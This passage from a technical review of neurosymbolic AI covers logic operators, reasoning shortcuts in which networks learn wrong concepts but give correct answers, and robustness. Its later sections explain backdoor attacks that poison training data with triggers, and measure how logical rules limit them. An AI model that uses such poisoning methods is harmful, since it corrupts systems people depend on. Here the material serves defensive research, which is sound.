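The choice affects what the network learns. For an image labelled "stop", the Gödel version would train only the red-light output, and the Łukasiewicz version would train neither output, because it already counts the condition as completely true. Van Krieken and colleagues found that many operators, including some of the best known, were highly unsuitable for training networks. They got the largest improvements from unusual combinations that did not obey the normal laws of logic.

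Badreddine and colleagues prefer the product version, though it still causes problems at extreme values. For instance, when both inputs to "or" are exactly 1, changing either one does not change the result. Badreddine and colleagues therefore shift the inputs very slightly away from such values, which makes training more stable but the logic inexact.

With fuzzy logic, a rule's score can also depend on how the rule is written. For example, red_light ∨ pedestrian is logically equivalent to red_light ∨ (¬red_light ∧ pedestrian), the form in the circuit, but product fuzzy logic gives 0.92 for the first and 0.902 for the second. When Xu and colleagues tried fuzzy logic on the digit images, one way of writing the "exactly one digit" rule always gave a score of 1, so the network could learn nothing from it. The semantic loss, by contrast, is always the same for equivalent rules.

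A rule can also get a perfect fuzzy score without being true. Suppose the car had to stop for any of three hazards and the network gave each of them 0.4. Łukasiewicz "or" would give 1, but rounding each score would give no hazards.

### Working backwards from the answer

Abductive learning keeps the rule in its original logical form. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the training cycle as follows.

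1. The network predicts the concepts.
2. A reasoning program checks whether the rule leads from these concepts to the correct answer.
3. If it doesn't, the program lists all the combinations of concepts that would.
4. It selects the one that best fits the network's prediction.
5. The network trains on that combination as if a person had supplied it.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to a red light and 0.4 to a pedestrian in an image labelled "stop". Rounding both probabilities to zero would lead to "go". Three combinations would lead to "stop": a red light alone, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, a pedestrian alone, with 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and both, with 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The program selects the most probable of these, a pedestrian alone, and trains the network to predict a pedestrian and no red light.

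If the image shows a red light and no pedestrian, the network has learned two mistakes from one example. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* warns that later rounds can reinforce such errors. DeepProbLog would raise both probabilities because it accounts for all three combinations. Neither method can determine from the label alone which hazard the image contains. A network can learn concepts with the wrong meaning under any of the four methods.

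### Encouraged or enforced

For predictability, it matters most whether the rule still operates when the network is in use. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish between encouraging a system to comply and enforcing compliance. A penalty during training can guide a network towards the desired behaviour, but training may trade it off against other goals, and it doesn't guarantee compliance on new inputs. A layer that applies the rule while the network is in use can exclude outputs that break it.

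| Method | Role of the rule in training | Role of the rule in use | Can the output break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Determines the probability of each action | The same | No |
| Semantic loss | Adds a penalty | None | Yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Scores the output with fuzzy logic | Helps choose the action | Yes, if the reported concepts already break it |
| Abductive learning | Corrects the concepts | Determines the action | No |

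The answers in the last column follow Marconato and colleagues and take the network's concepts as given. A network trained with the semantic loss is certain to obey the rule only on examples where the penalty has fallen to exactly zero, and even then it might break the rule on new images.

Logic Tensor Networks take the most probable combination of concepts and then choose the action that best satisfies the rule. This works for the simple stop rule, because every combination has one permitted action. But if the knowledge also includes that a light can't be red and green at once, and the network gives red 0.6 and green 0.7, the most probable combination has both colours. That combination violates the knowledge whatever the car does, yet the system still outputs an action. The probabilistic formula would give every combination with both colours a weight of zero and share the probability among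 the others. Some newer fuzzy systems have an extra layer that makes all outputs comply with the knowledge.

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, arrange such assurances on a scale. It runs from networks trained without any requirements, which people have to test from outside, to networks whose design guarantees that they meet the requirement. Fuzzy constraints and layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability fall in between. Albinhassan and colleagues' household planner had such a layer, which gave zero probability to words that would lead to an impossible action.

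Enforcing the rule limits what the system can do, but people who know the rule may still not foresee what the car will do. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to a red light and 0.3 to a pedestrian. DeepProbLog calculates a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58 for "stop", so the car stops if it takes the more probable action. With the same rule and numbers, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning start from the most probable combination, a clear road, so the car goes. Marconato and colleagues note that the methods agree when the network is certain of its concepts but can differ when it isn't.

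The zero in the probabilistic formula rules out only the combination of "go" and "pedestrian present", and the network is rarely certain that a pedestrian is present. If the network gives a probability of 0.3 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the probability of "stop" is 0.44, so a car that took the more probable action would drive on despite a 44% chance that it should stop. Its engineers would presumably want it to stop at a probability well below 50%, but they would have to choose that threshold separately because the stop rule doesn't specify it.

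### The cost of exact answers

Each extra yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations in the formula, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Computing such a sum exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

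Many individual rules are much easier. If the car had to stop for any of 30 independent hazards, the program could multiply the probabilities that each hazard is absent and subtract the result from 1. Compiling a rule into a circuit is a general way of finding shortcuts like this. The program can then reuse the circuit for every image, and each run takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, however, the circuit grows exponentially, and Marra and colleagues acknowledge that building, storing and running it can take a lot of computing resources or even be impossible.

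Training time grows with problem size even in small experiments. When Manhaeve and colleagues taught DeepProbLog to sort lists of numbers, it needed 11 seconds of training to reach full accuracy with practice lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six.

The semantic loss uses the circuit only during training, and engineers can delete it afterwards. DeepProbLog has to run its logical calculation every time it answers a question, so the stronger guarantee requires more computation in use. Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning avoid the full sum, but Marconato and colleagues report that they are more likely to get stuck on a poor solution during training. Abductive learning also has to search for suitable combinations, and an early paper on the method, *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), describes this search as done "in a naive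 way".

Approximations take less computation but may weaken the guarantee. A program that samples combinations at random can miss a rare one. Engineers can also train a second network to imitate the exact calculation, but that network might give a forbidden output a small probability instead of zero.

### Approximation, differentiability and independence

Marra and colleagues reply to several common objections in a paper that came out of a 2026 workshop organised by the French research agency CNRS. They briefly review existing methods and report no new experiments.

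On the amount of computation needed, they point to algorithms that calculate a lower and an upper limit for a probability and gradually bring them closer together. Suppose the car's program first considers the case of a red light. The rule requires a stop whether or not there is a pedestrian, so the probability of "stop" is at least 0.9, and the program can decide without examining the other cases. If it needs a more exact answer, it can add the case of a pedestrian without a red light, which brings the total to 0.92. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) explains how to guide the calculation in DeepProbLog programs with a logic oracle, a procedure that answers logical questions during the calculation.

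The limits are certified, meaning the true value of the sum is guaranteed to lie between them. This preserves a weaker guarantee, for example that the probability of "go" is at most 0.1. But narrowing the limits can take a very long time for a difficult rule. If the car has to act while the probability of "stop" could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, it needs a safe default that its engineers chose in advance.

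Engineers can also use an approximation during training and an exact solver for predictions. Marra and colleagues describe a protein-design system that works this way. Its approximation takes little computation, which allows the system to learn from proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. A poor approximation may make the network less accurate, but the solver still applies its constraints to the predictions.

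The second objection, from LeCun, is that the symbolic part has to be differentiable. Marra and colleagues answer that training requires only a way to work out how the network's output should change, and that several methods do this without differentiating the rule. The stop rule jumps between true and false, but the probability of having to stop, 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q), where r and q are the probabilities of a red light and a pedestrian, changes smoothly and so can be differentiated. Abductive learning gives the network corrected concepts to copy, while EM-NeSy gives it updated probabilities. In EM-NeSy, given that the correct action is "stop", the probability of a red light rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.92 = 0.98 and that of a pedestrian from 0.2 to 0.2/0.92 = 0.22, and the network trains towards these numbers. Other methods run an ordinary solver several times with slightly different inputs and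 estimate from its answers how the network should change.

The third objection is that the figure of 0.92 assumes red lights and pedestrians are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. This is doubtful, since people often cross when the cars have a red light. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, the probability of "stop" would be 0.9. If they avoided red lights as far as these two probabilities allow, it would be 1. The three fuzzy versions of "or" give these same results (0.9, 0.92 and 1), so choosing between them resembles assuming how often the two hazards occur together.

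Marra and colleagues reply that a system's designers choose whether to assume independence. DeepProbLog's basic random facts are independent, but its rules can link them. For example, a program could give pedestrians a probability of 0.22 when there is a red light and 0.02 when there isn't. The overall probability of a pedestrian would still be 0.2, but the probability of a clear road would be 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the probability of "stop" would be 0.902. Someone has to supply the extra numbers or the data to learn them from. Marra and colleagues accept that the known problems with uncertainty and misread concepts still matter when designers assume independence.

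## Can a system obey its rules and still misread the world?

The risk that a network learns concepts with the wrong meaning is a modern form of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. He asked how the symbols in a program could mean anything without a person to interpret them, and compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for.

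Harnad distinguished discrimination from identification. A system discriminates if it gives different things different symbols, such as one for pictures of horses and another for pictures of cats. It identifies if the symbol it gives to horses is the one that means "horse". MYCIN needed neither ability because a doctor chose the words, but a hybrid system has to learn both, usually from the final answers alone.

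A hybrid system can give correct answers that comply with its rules while its concepts carry the wrong meaning, a problem researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, describe a loose consensus among researchers that the rules would prevent this, and that any badly learned concepts were accidents of training. They and others have since shown that the problem is more basic than that.

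### Two sums and a stop rule

Suppose a hybrid learns to add handwritten digits, as DeepProbLog did, with a network that reads each image separately. There are only two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. Marconato and colleagues give this as one of the readings the network might learn:

| Image | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
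| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the first example becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second becomes 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers are right. But if a user enters images of a 2 and a 4, the system reads them as 4 and 3, adds them correctly as its rule requires, and outputs 7 instead of 6.

There are many such shortcuts. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit both examples. Only one is correct, and the training labels don't distinguish it from the other 59.

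The stop rule has the same weakness, because a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops the car every time it should. Suppose the manufacturer installs the network in an ambulance and adds a sensible rule that, in an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light if there is no pedestrian. If someone steps into the road during an emergency, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

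A shortcut can also develop when a system learns one task after another. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that must decide whether two objects are the same colour. Its first task contains only grey and red objects, and it learns to name both colours correctly. The second contains only green and blue objects. The system can get every answer right while calling green "grey" and blue "red", because it only has to give the two colours different names. It then fails on a later task that puts a green object next to a grey one, because it calls both grey.

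### What the rule still guarantees

A shortcut doesn't make a system less repeatable or bounded, because the rule applies only to the concepts the system reports. Marconato and colleagues therefore don't regard shortcuts as a problem when people want only accurate, rule-abiding answers on the kind of data the system was trained on.

When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log reads "red light, therefore stop". The log accurately records how the program reached its decision, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to find out what was on the road. Because stopping was the right action, nobody has much reason to check the log.

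Formal checks can mislead people. An engineer might prove that a self-driving car always stops when `pedestrian` is true. If the network never sets `pedestrian` to true, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for people in the road.

How well people can predict the system's behaviour depends on what they know. In ordinary traffic, anyone can predict that the car will stop for pedestrians. Someone who had read only the ambulance's rules would confidently predict the same of the ambulance and be wrong. But an engineer who had compared the network's outputs with labelled images, and knew that it classified pedestrians as red lights, could correctly predict that the ambulance would not stop.

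### Counting the shortcuts

Collecting more images of a 4 next to a 5 would not help the adding system, because all 60 readings would fit the new images too. With the stop rule, even images of every possible situation would not rule out every shortcut. A red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together all call for a stop. The network can report each of these three situations as any of the three without changing the action, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, one correct and 26 shortcuts.

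Marconato, Teso and Passerini give the general formula for training data that covers every situation without errors:

number of readings that fit = Π_y |S_y|^|S_y|

Here S_y is the set of concept combinations that lead to the answer y, |S_y| is the number of combinations, and Π_y multiplies the results for all the answers. For the car, the product is 3³ for "stop" times 1¹ for "go", or 27. The product is 1 only if each answer has a single concept combination that leads to it.

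A more general version also covers incomplete data and restricted networks:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

In this formula, g is the true situation, α is a reading that turns true situations into reported ones, and β is the rule that turns a situation into an answer. The sum counts the readings that always lead to the right answer, and subtracting 1 removes the correct reading. The formula represents the four causes of shortcuts that the researchers identify.

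- The knowledge (β). If the car had a different action for each of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian, only the correct reading would fit.
- The training data (the situations g). In the adding system, two well-chosen examples remove all 59 shortcuts. If two images of a 5 have the label 10, the network has to read a 5 correctly. The first example then fixes the 4, a new example of 5 and 3 with the label 8 fixes the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.
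- The objective (the condition in the braces). Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so every reading that produces them does equally well.
- The class of networks (the readings α in the sum). A network that can learn fewer readings has fewer shortcuts available.

These counts show which shortcuts are possible, not how often networks learn them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) measured how often they do on two small tasks, with training data for every combination. The tasks were adding two digits and determining whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. In the three-bit task, the network received the true bits, so it had nothing difficult to perceive. The researchers trained networks with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks until 30 of each fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of these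 networks had learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, as had between 83% and 100% of those trained on addition.

When the researchers made the network process each digit or bit separately, the figure fell to zero in both tasks. A network can swap two digits without affecting their sum only if it processes them together. With three bits, reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would turn an odd number of ones into an even number, so training would correct the mistake, whereas with two bits it would never affect the answer.

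### What the theory proves

Yang and colleagues proved an impossibility result in 2024, which Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview. The proof uses knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that the correct answer rules out. If the only concepts are a red light and a pedestrian, there are four combinations. "Go" rules out three and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 2 if half the images call for a stop. The highest useful value is 3, where every answer leaves one possible combination.

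Yang and colleagues showed that whenever the average is below this maximum, some network gives perfect answers with arbitrarily wrong concepts. They assumed that the answers follow from the true concepts by the rule, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any way of assigning concepts to inputs. The theorem shows that training on answers alone can't guarantee good concepts in such a task, but not that every network will learn bad ones.

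The main positive result is an identifiability theorem, meaning that it gives conditions under which the data fit only one set of concepts. It makes these assumptions:

1. The true concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the answer, and the rule is correct.
2. Each input has one definite set of true concepts, so no image is ambiguous.
3. Each combination of concepts leads to exactly one answer.
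4. Spreading probability between two combinations that call for different answers leaves the system less certain of its answer than committing to one of them could. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition, as do some versions of Logic Tensor Networks.

If these conditions hold and the shortcut count is zero, any network that fits the answers perfectly has also learned the correct concepts. The count covers only readings that always report the same situation in the same way, so the fourth assumption is needed to exclude networks that mix several readings.

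Both theorems concern networks that fit unlimited data perfectly. Wang and colleagues (2023) proved a result for limited data when the same network reads each part of the input separately. It applies if putting the same concept in every part gives a different answer for each concept. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums, but the two-bit task doesn't because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both contain an even number of ones. For tasks that meet it, the concept error is at most roughly the k-th root of the error in the answers, where k is the number of parts. With two digits, an error of 1 in 10,000 in the sums limits the error in reading digits to on the order of 1 in 100. This bound requires doubles in the data, and the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 has none.

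### Right answers and wrong concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also tested the effect of incomplete training data on networks that read each digit separately. In one task, the training examples contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even digits or two odd ones. In another, the network was given three pairs and had to predict their sum, their product or both. The table gives F1 scores for answers and then for concepts. An F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system reports most of the cases it should and few that it shouldn't.

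| Task and training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs, answers only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| With some concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| With both, and an entropy term | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |
| Three pairs, sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
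| Three pairs, product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Three pairs, sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

(Reconstruction requires the system to redraw the image from its concepts. The entropy term rewards the network for using all its concepts.)

In the first row, the network trained with the semantic loss gets nearly every sum right but misreads nearly every digit. Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so a score near zero means the network has learned a consistent but mistaken reading. No single remedy reliably fixed the digit readings in this task, and even with all three, this network scored only 47.2 on digits.

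The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset that the stop rule comes from, with all 21 of its yes-or-no concepts and all four actions. The researchers chose DeepProbLog because it guarantees that outputs follow the rules.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
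| Actions and concept labels, with an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Shortcuts probably don't account for all the wrong concepts here. A network trained only on the concept labels reached just 60.3, so some of the concepts must be hard to recognise or badly labelled. The gap between 39.4 and about 60 better indicates the harm from training on actions alone. The network with the worst concepts also chose better actions than any network trained with concept labels, so a developer who compared only the actions would pick it.

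These results date from 2023. In 2024 Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a set of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks for testing a system's concepts as well as its answers. Its countrss tool estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network. The tool translates the counting formula into a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count its solutions. It assumes that the network processes the parts of the input separately, because the calculation would otherwise be far too large. In 2026 Takemura and colleagues added a procedure that checks whether a task has any shortcuts, without counting them.

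One rsbench task, MNIST-Half, has only four kinds of training example: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how the network must read 0 and 1. If it can output only the digits 0 to 4, three ways of reading the digits fit all four sums. In one of the two wrong ways, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, so the system would calculate 3 + 4 as 5.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, report that their method significantly reduced shortcuts on this and similar tasks. They credit a one-to-one link between the network's outputs and the statements in the logic program. However, the rules they give for MNIST-Half contain more information than addition does. Their rule for a sum of 5 accepts only a 2 followed by a 3, although 3 + 2 and 1 + 4 also make 5. Such rules are enough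 to exclude both wrong readings. Unless the competing systems had the same rules, the extra information could explain much of the improvement.

Takemura and Inoue study a second kind of shortcut, in which the network satisfies a rule by never triggering it. They removed all the labels for the digit 6 from the training data and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down image. A car required only to obey "if there is a pedestrian, stop" could do so by never reporting a pedestrian.

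### Remedies and their costs

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. For the stop rule, the formulas in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* give these totals when the training images cover every situation:

| What the training includes | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 27 |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" situations | 9 |
| Concept labels for two of them | 3 |
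| Concept labels for all three | 1 |
| Reconstruction, no concept labels | 6 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels for two situations | 1 |

A flexible network can learn the labelled situations correctly and still get unlabelled ones wrong, so in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts. The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA have 2²¹ = 2,097,152 combinations, although many can't occur on a real road. Annotators also wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many BDD-OIA images, and the network failed to learn those concepts even with labels.

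Developers could ask a large vision model to label the concepts instead. Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models got some basic visual concepts wrong. Newer models may do better, but somebody would still have to check their labels. Prototype-based grounding, a method also from 2025, needs only a few labelled examples of each concept. It trains the network to classify new images by their similarity to these examples. This can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation. Images of the digit 7 probably do, but images of a concept such as "road clear" may not.

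People can also add rules, such as that a light can't be red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will break this rule whenever someone crosses at a green light, so training will correct it as long as such images are in the data. Adding a rule takes little effort when an expert can think of a suitable fact. This isn't possible when the task is addition, because any extra restriction would change what addition means.

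Training on several tasks at once has much the same effect as adding rules, since the concepts have to work for all of them, but the choice of tasks matters. If the adding system also has to determine whether the first digit is larger, it can no longer use the shortcut in the table above, but it can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for both the sum and the product. They write that only the correct reading then fits, but on their two examples a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets the sums and products right. A further example with a 2 and a 4 would exclude this swap, because the network would read them as 3 and 5 and get a sum of 8 instead of 6. Each additional task also needs its own labels, and nobody has a general method for finding tasks that remove every shortcut.

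Reconstruction, which needs no labels, has a second network redraw the input from the concepts, so the first can't give two different digits the same name. This would remove both wrong readings in MNIST-Half, since each gives two digits the same name. It doesn't remove readings that only exchange names, such as the one in the table at the start. Redrawing is fairly easy for a digit but not for a street described by 21 yes-or-no facts, and the extra network makes training slower and harder.

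Processing objects separately also avoids the need for concept labels, and it would be enough for the stop rule. If the red-light output depended only on the traffic lights and the pedestrian output only on the people, only one of the 27 readings would be possible. But engineers need a detector that can already find traffic lights and people, and its mistakes carry over into the concepts.

In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues summarise how well ten remedies have worked. Concept labels and prototypes removed all shortcuts in the arithmetic tasks and in two sets of computer-generated scenes. On BDD-OIA, researchers had tried four of the ten, including these two, but none had removed all the shortcuts.

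These remedies assume that people supply the rule. If the system also has to learn the rule, it can have far more ways to get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose a system has to output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and the training data never has an even digit followed by an odd one. The system could learn to assign 1 to an odd digit and 0 to an even one, then subtract the second value from the first. This fits all the training examples, but for a 2 followed by a 3 the system would output −1. Concept labels help less here, because a system can identify the concepts correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

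### Networks that report their own uncertainty

If some shortcuts remain, it would help to know which concepts they affect. Ordinary hybrids give little indication, because they tend to be very confident even in concepts with the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains 5 to 10 networks and encourages them to interpret the concepts differently. One might report pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse. Averaging their outputs then gives low confidence for these two concepts and high confidence for green lights, which the networks interpret the same way. Each network chooses the right action, so the averaged output does too.

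A single network can't easily express this kind of uncertainty if it treats its concepts as independent, as many hybrids do to simplify the calculation. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, but the network can't tell which of the two is present. It should give a 50% chance to a pedestrian alone and 50% to a red light alone, both of which lead to "stop". But if it gives each concept an independent probability of 0.5, the probability of neither is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the car has a 25% chance of "go". Training penalises this and pushes the network towards a confident answer, which may be wrong. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids the problem by having a single network fill in the concepts one after another, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. In experiments, it did at least as well as bears at matching its confidence to its accuracy and at identifying concepts in unfamiliar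 data.

Neither method removes a shortcut, and agreement between networks doesn't prove that they are right, since they may all have learned the same wrong reading. But developers can use disagreement to decide what to label. In experiments, the bears method corrected the concepts with fewer labels than the usual approach of requesting labels for whatever a single network is uncertain about. For the stop rule, this would mean asking people to label pedestrians and red lights but not green lights.

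## Do rules protect against tampering, noise and unfamiliar inputs?

A hybrid can learn to misread its concepts by accident, or an attacker can cause it to. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen output, called the target. The trained model works normally on ordinary images, so its owner notices nothing, but it tends to output the target when the trigger appears.

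Strict rules might help because they can exclude some outputs. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tested this on DeepProbLog, whose rules still apply when the system is in use. They compared it with plain networks that had the same image processing and training data but used a learned final stage instead of rules. They poisoned 10% of the training examples and trained each model five times from different random seeds. The attacker could change images and final labels but not the rules.

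### Poisoned training data

The models had four tasks.

- Addition and multiplication: the model receives an image of one digit and a second digit as a plain number, which the attacker can't change.
- Clothing: the model sees one item and is told the type of another. It has to name the item in the image, and the rules require the two to suit the same season and go on different parts of the body.
- Driving: a network reports 21 yes-or-no concepts from a computer-generated street scene, and the rules turn them into actions.

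Corallo and colleagues tried four kinds of trigger. One failed against both models in arithmetic, so the table averages the other three. A success means the model classified an image correctly without the trigger and gave the target when the trigger was added. Reachability is the highest success rate the rules should permit.

| Task and target | Reachability | Success on hybrid | Success on plain network |
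|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 10.5% | 9% | 91% |
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 10.2% | 9% | 84% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Clothing, bag | 81.2% | 81% | 99% |
| Clothing, T-shirt | 60.5% | 58% | 99% |
| Driving, "forward" | 100% | 82% | 80% |
| Driving, "forward and stop" | 0% | 0% | 79% |

In the addition task, these attacks succeeded in 84% to 99.9% of cases on the plain network and in at most about 10% on the hybrid, across all three targets. In the driving task, the rules always blocked the contradictory output "forward and stop", but legitimate actions were about as easy to force in both models. One of these was taking no action at all, which the rules allowed even though no scene in the original data had that label. The most effective trigger forced it in 99% of cases.

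### Reachability

Suppose a trigger makes the network read every digit as a 7. The addition program then outputs 13 only when the supplied number is 6, which happens about a tenth of the time. If the trigger made the network read every digit as an 8, the supplied number would have to be 5, so the attacker would do no better. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target t as

R(t) = max_z Pr_c[ K(z, c) = t ]

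Here z is the concept the trigger makes the network output, c is the information supplied separately, and K(z, c) is the result the rules derive from the two. For each z, Pr_c is the share of test cases in which this result is the target, and max_z takes the highest share the attacker can get by choosing z.

In multiplication, reading every digit in the image as 0 gives a product of 0, so the target 0 has 100% reachability. No two digits multiply to 13, so its reachability is zero. For 24, the supplied number has to be 3, 4, 6 or 8, and each pairs with a different digit in the image, so any one reading works only about a tenth of the time. Attacks aimed at 24 succeeded only with those four numbers. In the driving task, all the concepts come from the image, so reachability is 100% if any combination of them leads to the target and zero otherwise.

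Reachability limits an attack's success because the attacker controls only z. This limit assumes that the trigger always makes the network output the same concept, and it wouldn't hold if the attacker could match the trigger to the supplied number.

An engineer can calculate reachability before training a network or knowing what the trigger looks like. The engineer can therefore foresee one kind of failure in a way that isn't possible for a plain network, where the same attacks could force even impossible products. But the engineer needs to know how often each value of c occurs. If all types of clothing were equally common as the second item, "T-shirt" would have a reachability of 40%, but the attacks succeeded 58% of the time because compatible items came up more often. Reachability also gives only the worst case. One of the triggers forced "Forward" in only 59% of cases, although its reachability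 is 100%. An attacker who knew the rules could also calculate reachability and choose an easy target.

In the addition task, much of the protection comes from the supplied number, which the attacker can't change. If both digits came from images with triggers, an attacker might make the network read them as 6 and 7 every time, forcing a sum of 13. A product of 13 would still be impossible, because no two digits multiply to 13. Corallo and colleagues tested only tasks with a single image and acknowledge that several images could be manipulated together.

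### Wrong answers the attacker didn't choose

The hybrid can still give wrong answers when the attacker's success rate is low. In one breakdown of the addition results, attacks aimed at a sum of 0 succeeded in 96.6% of cases when the supplied number was 0, and never otherwise. The network must therefore have classified nearly all the triggered digits as 0. The network doesn't receive the supplied number, so it presumably misclassified them just as often when that number was 5. The program would then have output 5 whatever the digit was, which is wrong but doesn't count as a success because the target was 0.

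Corallo and colleagues found direct signs of this damage inside the hybrid's network. Even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, the network learned to represent images containing the trigger as a separate group. The rules limited which outputs the trigger could produce, but they didn't stop the network from learning the trigger.

The rules protect much less against an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. The researchers gave each poisoned example the next label in the list, and again one trigger failed in arithmetic. With the other three, the attack on addition succeeded 93%, 86% and 83% of the time against the hybrid and 98%, 56% and 82% of the time against the plain network. The hybrid could learn to read each triggered digit as one higher, which gives a wrong sum without breaking the rules of addition. In driving, the two models were almost equally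 vulnerable, and in the clothing task the hybrid did somewhat better.

Multiplication was the exception, with attack success rates of 52%, 1% and 13% on the hybrid and 80% to 91% on the plain network. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible outputs. The choice of labels probably mattered too. If the supplied number is 4 and the digit is 3, the correct label is 12 and the poisoned label is 13, but no digit multiplied by 4 gives 13. Most of the poisoned labels would have contradicted the rules like this, so no reading of the digit would have fitted them. A different set of wrong labels might have made the attack more successful.

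### Noise and small disturbances

Tampering can also happen after training, when an attacker makes tiny changes to an input to cause a mistake. Inputs can also be disturbed without an attacker, for example by fog or blur. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested how both kinds of disturbance affect plain networks and hybrids built with Scallop. Scallop resembles DeepProbLog but saves time by considering only the most probable ways of reaching each answer. The plain networks and the hybrids used the same basic image or sound network. The table gives results for hybrids that considered the three most probable ways of reaching each answer.

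| Task | Accuracy, plain / hybrid | Share of accuracy lost to attack | Share lost to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 98.4% / 98.6% | 8.0% / 4.5% | 37.8% / 20.0% |
| Add five digits | 28.3% / 96.3% | 99.1% / 10.4% | 58.4% / 47.9% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% / 98.1% | 31.4% / 9.0% | 27.8% / 14.5% |
| Recognise animals and vehicles | 77.2% / 71.3% | 97.2% / 94.3% | 19.6% / 18.7% |
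| Identify leaves | 86.3% / 81.8% | 60.0% / 70.5% | 30.2% / 29.7% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% / 84.8% | 66.4% / 86.9% | not tested |
| Decide whether a line joins two dots | 72.6% / 73.4% | 71.3% / 99.0% | not tested |

The counting task is a fairer comparison than the five-digit sum, which the plain network could hardly do even on clean images. Both models counted about equally accurately on clean images, but the hybrid lost less than a third as much of its accuracy as the plain network under attack, and about half as much under corruption. A plain network has to learn to count as well as to recognise digits, and a disturbance can upset either ability. The hybrid's counting is fixed, so a disturbance can upset only its digit recognition.

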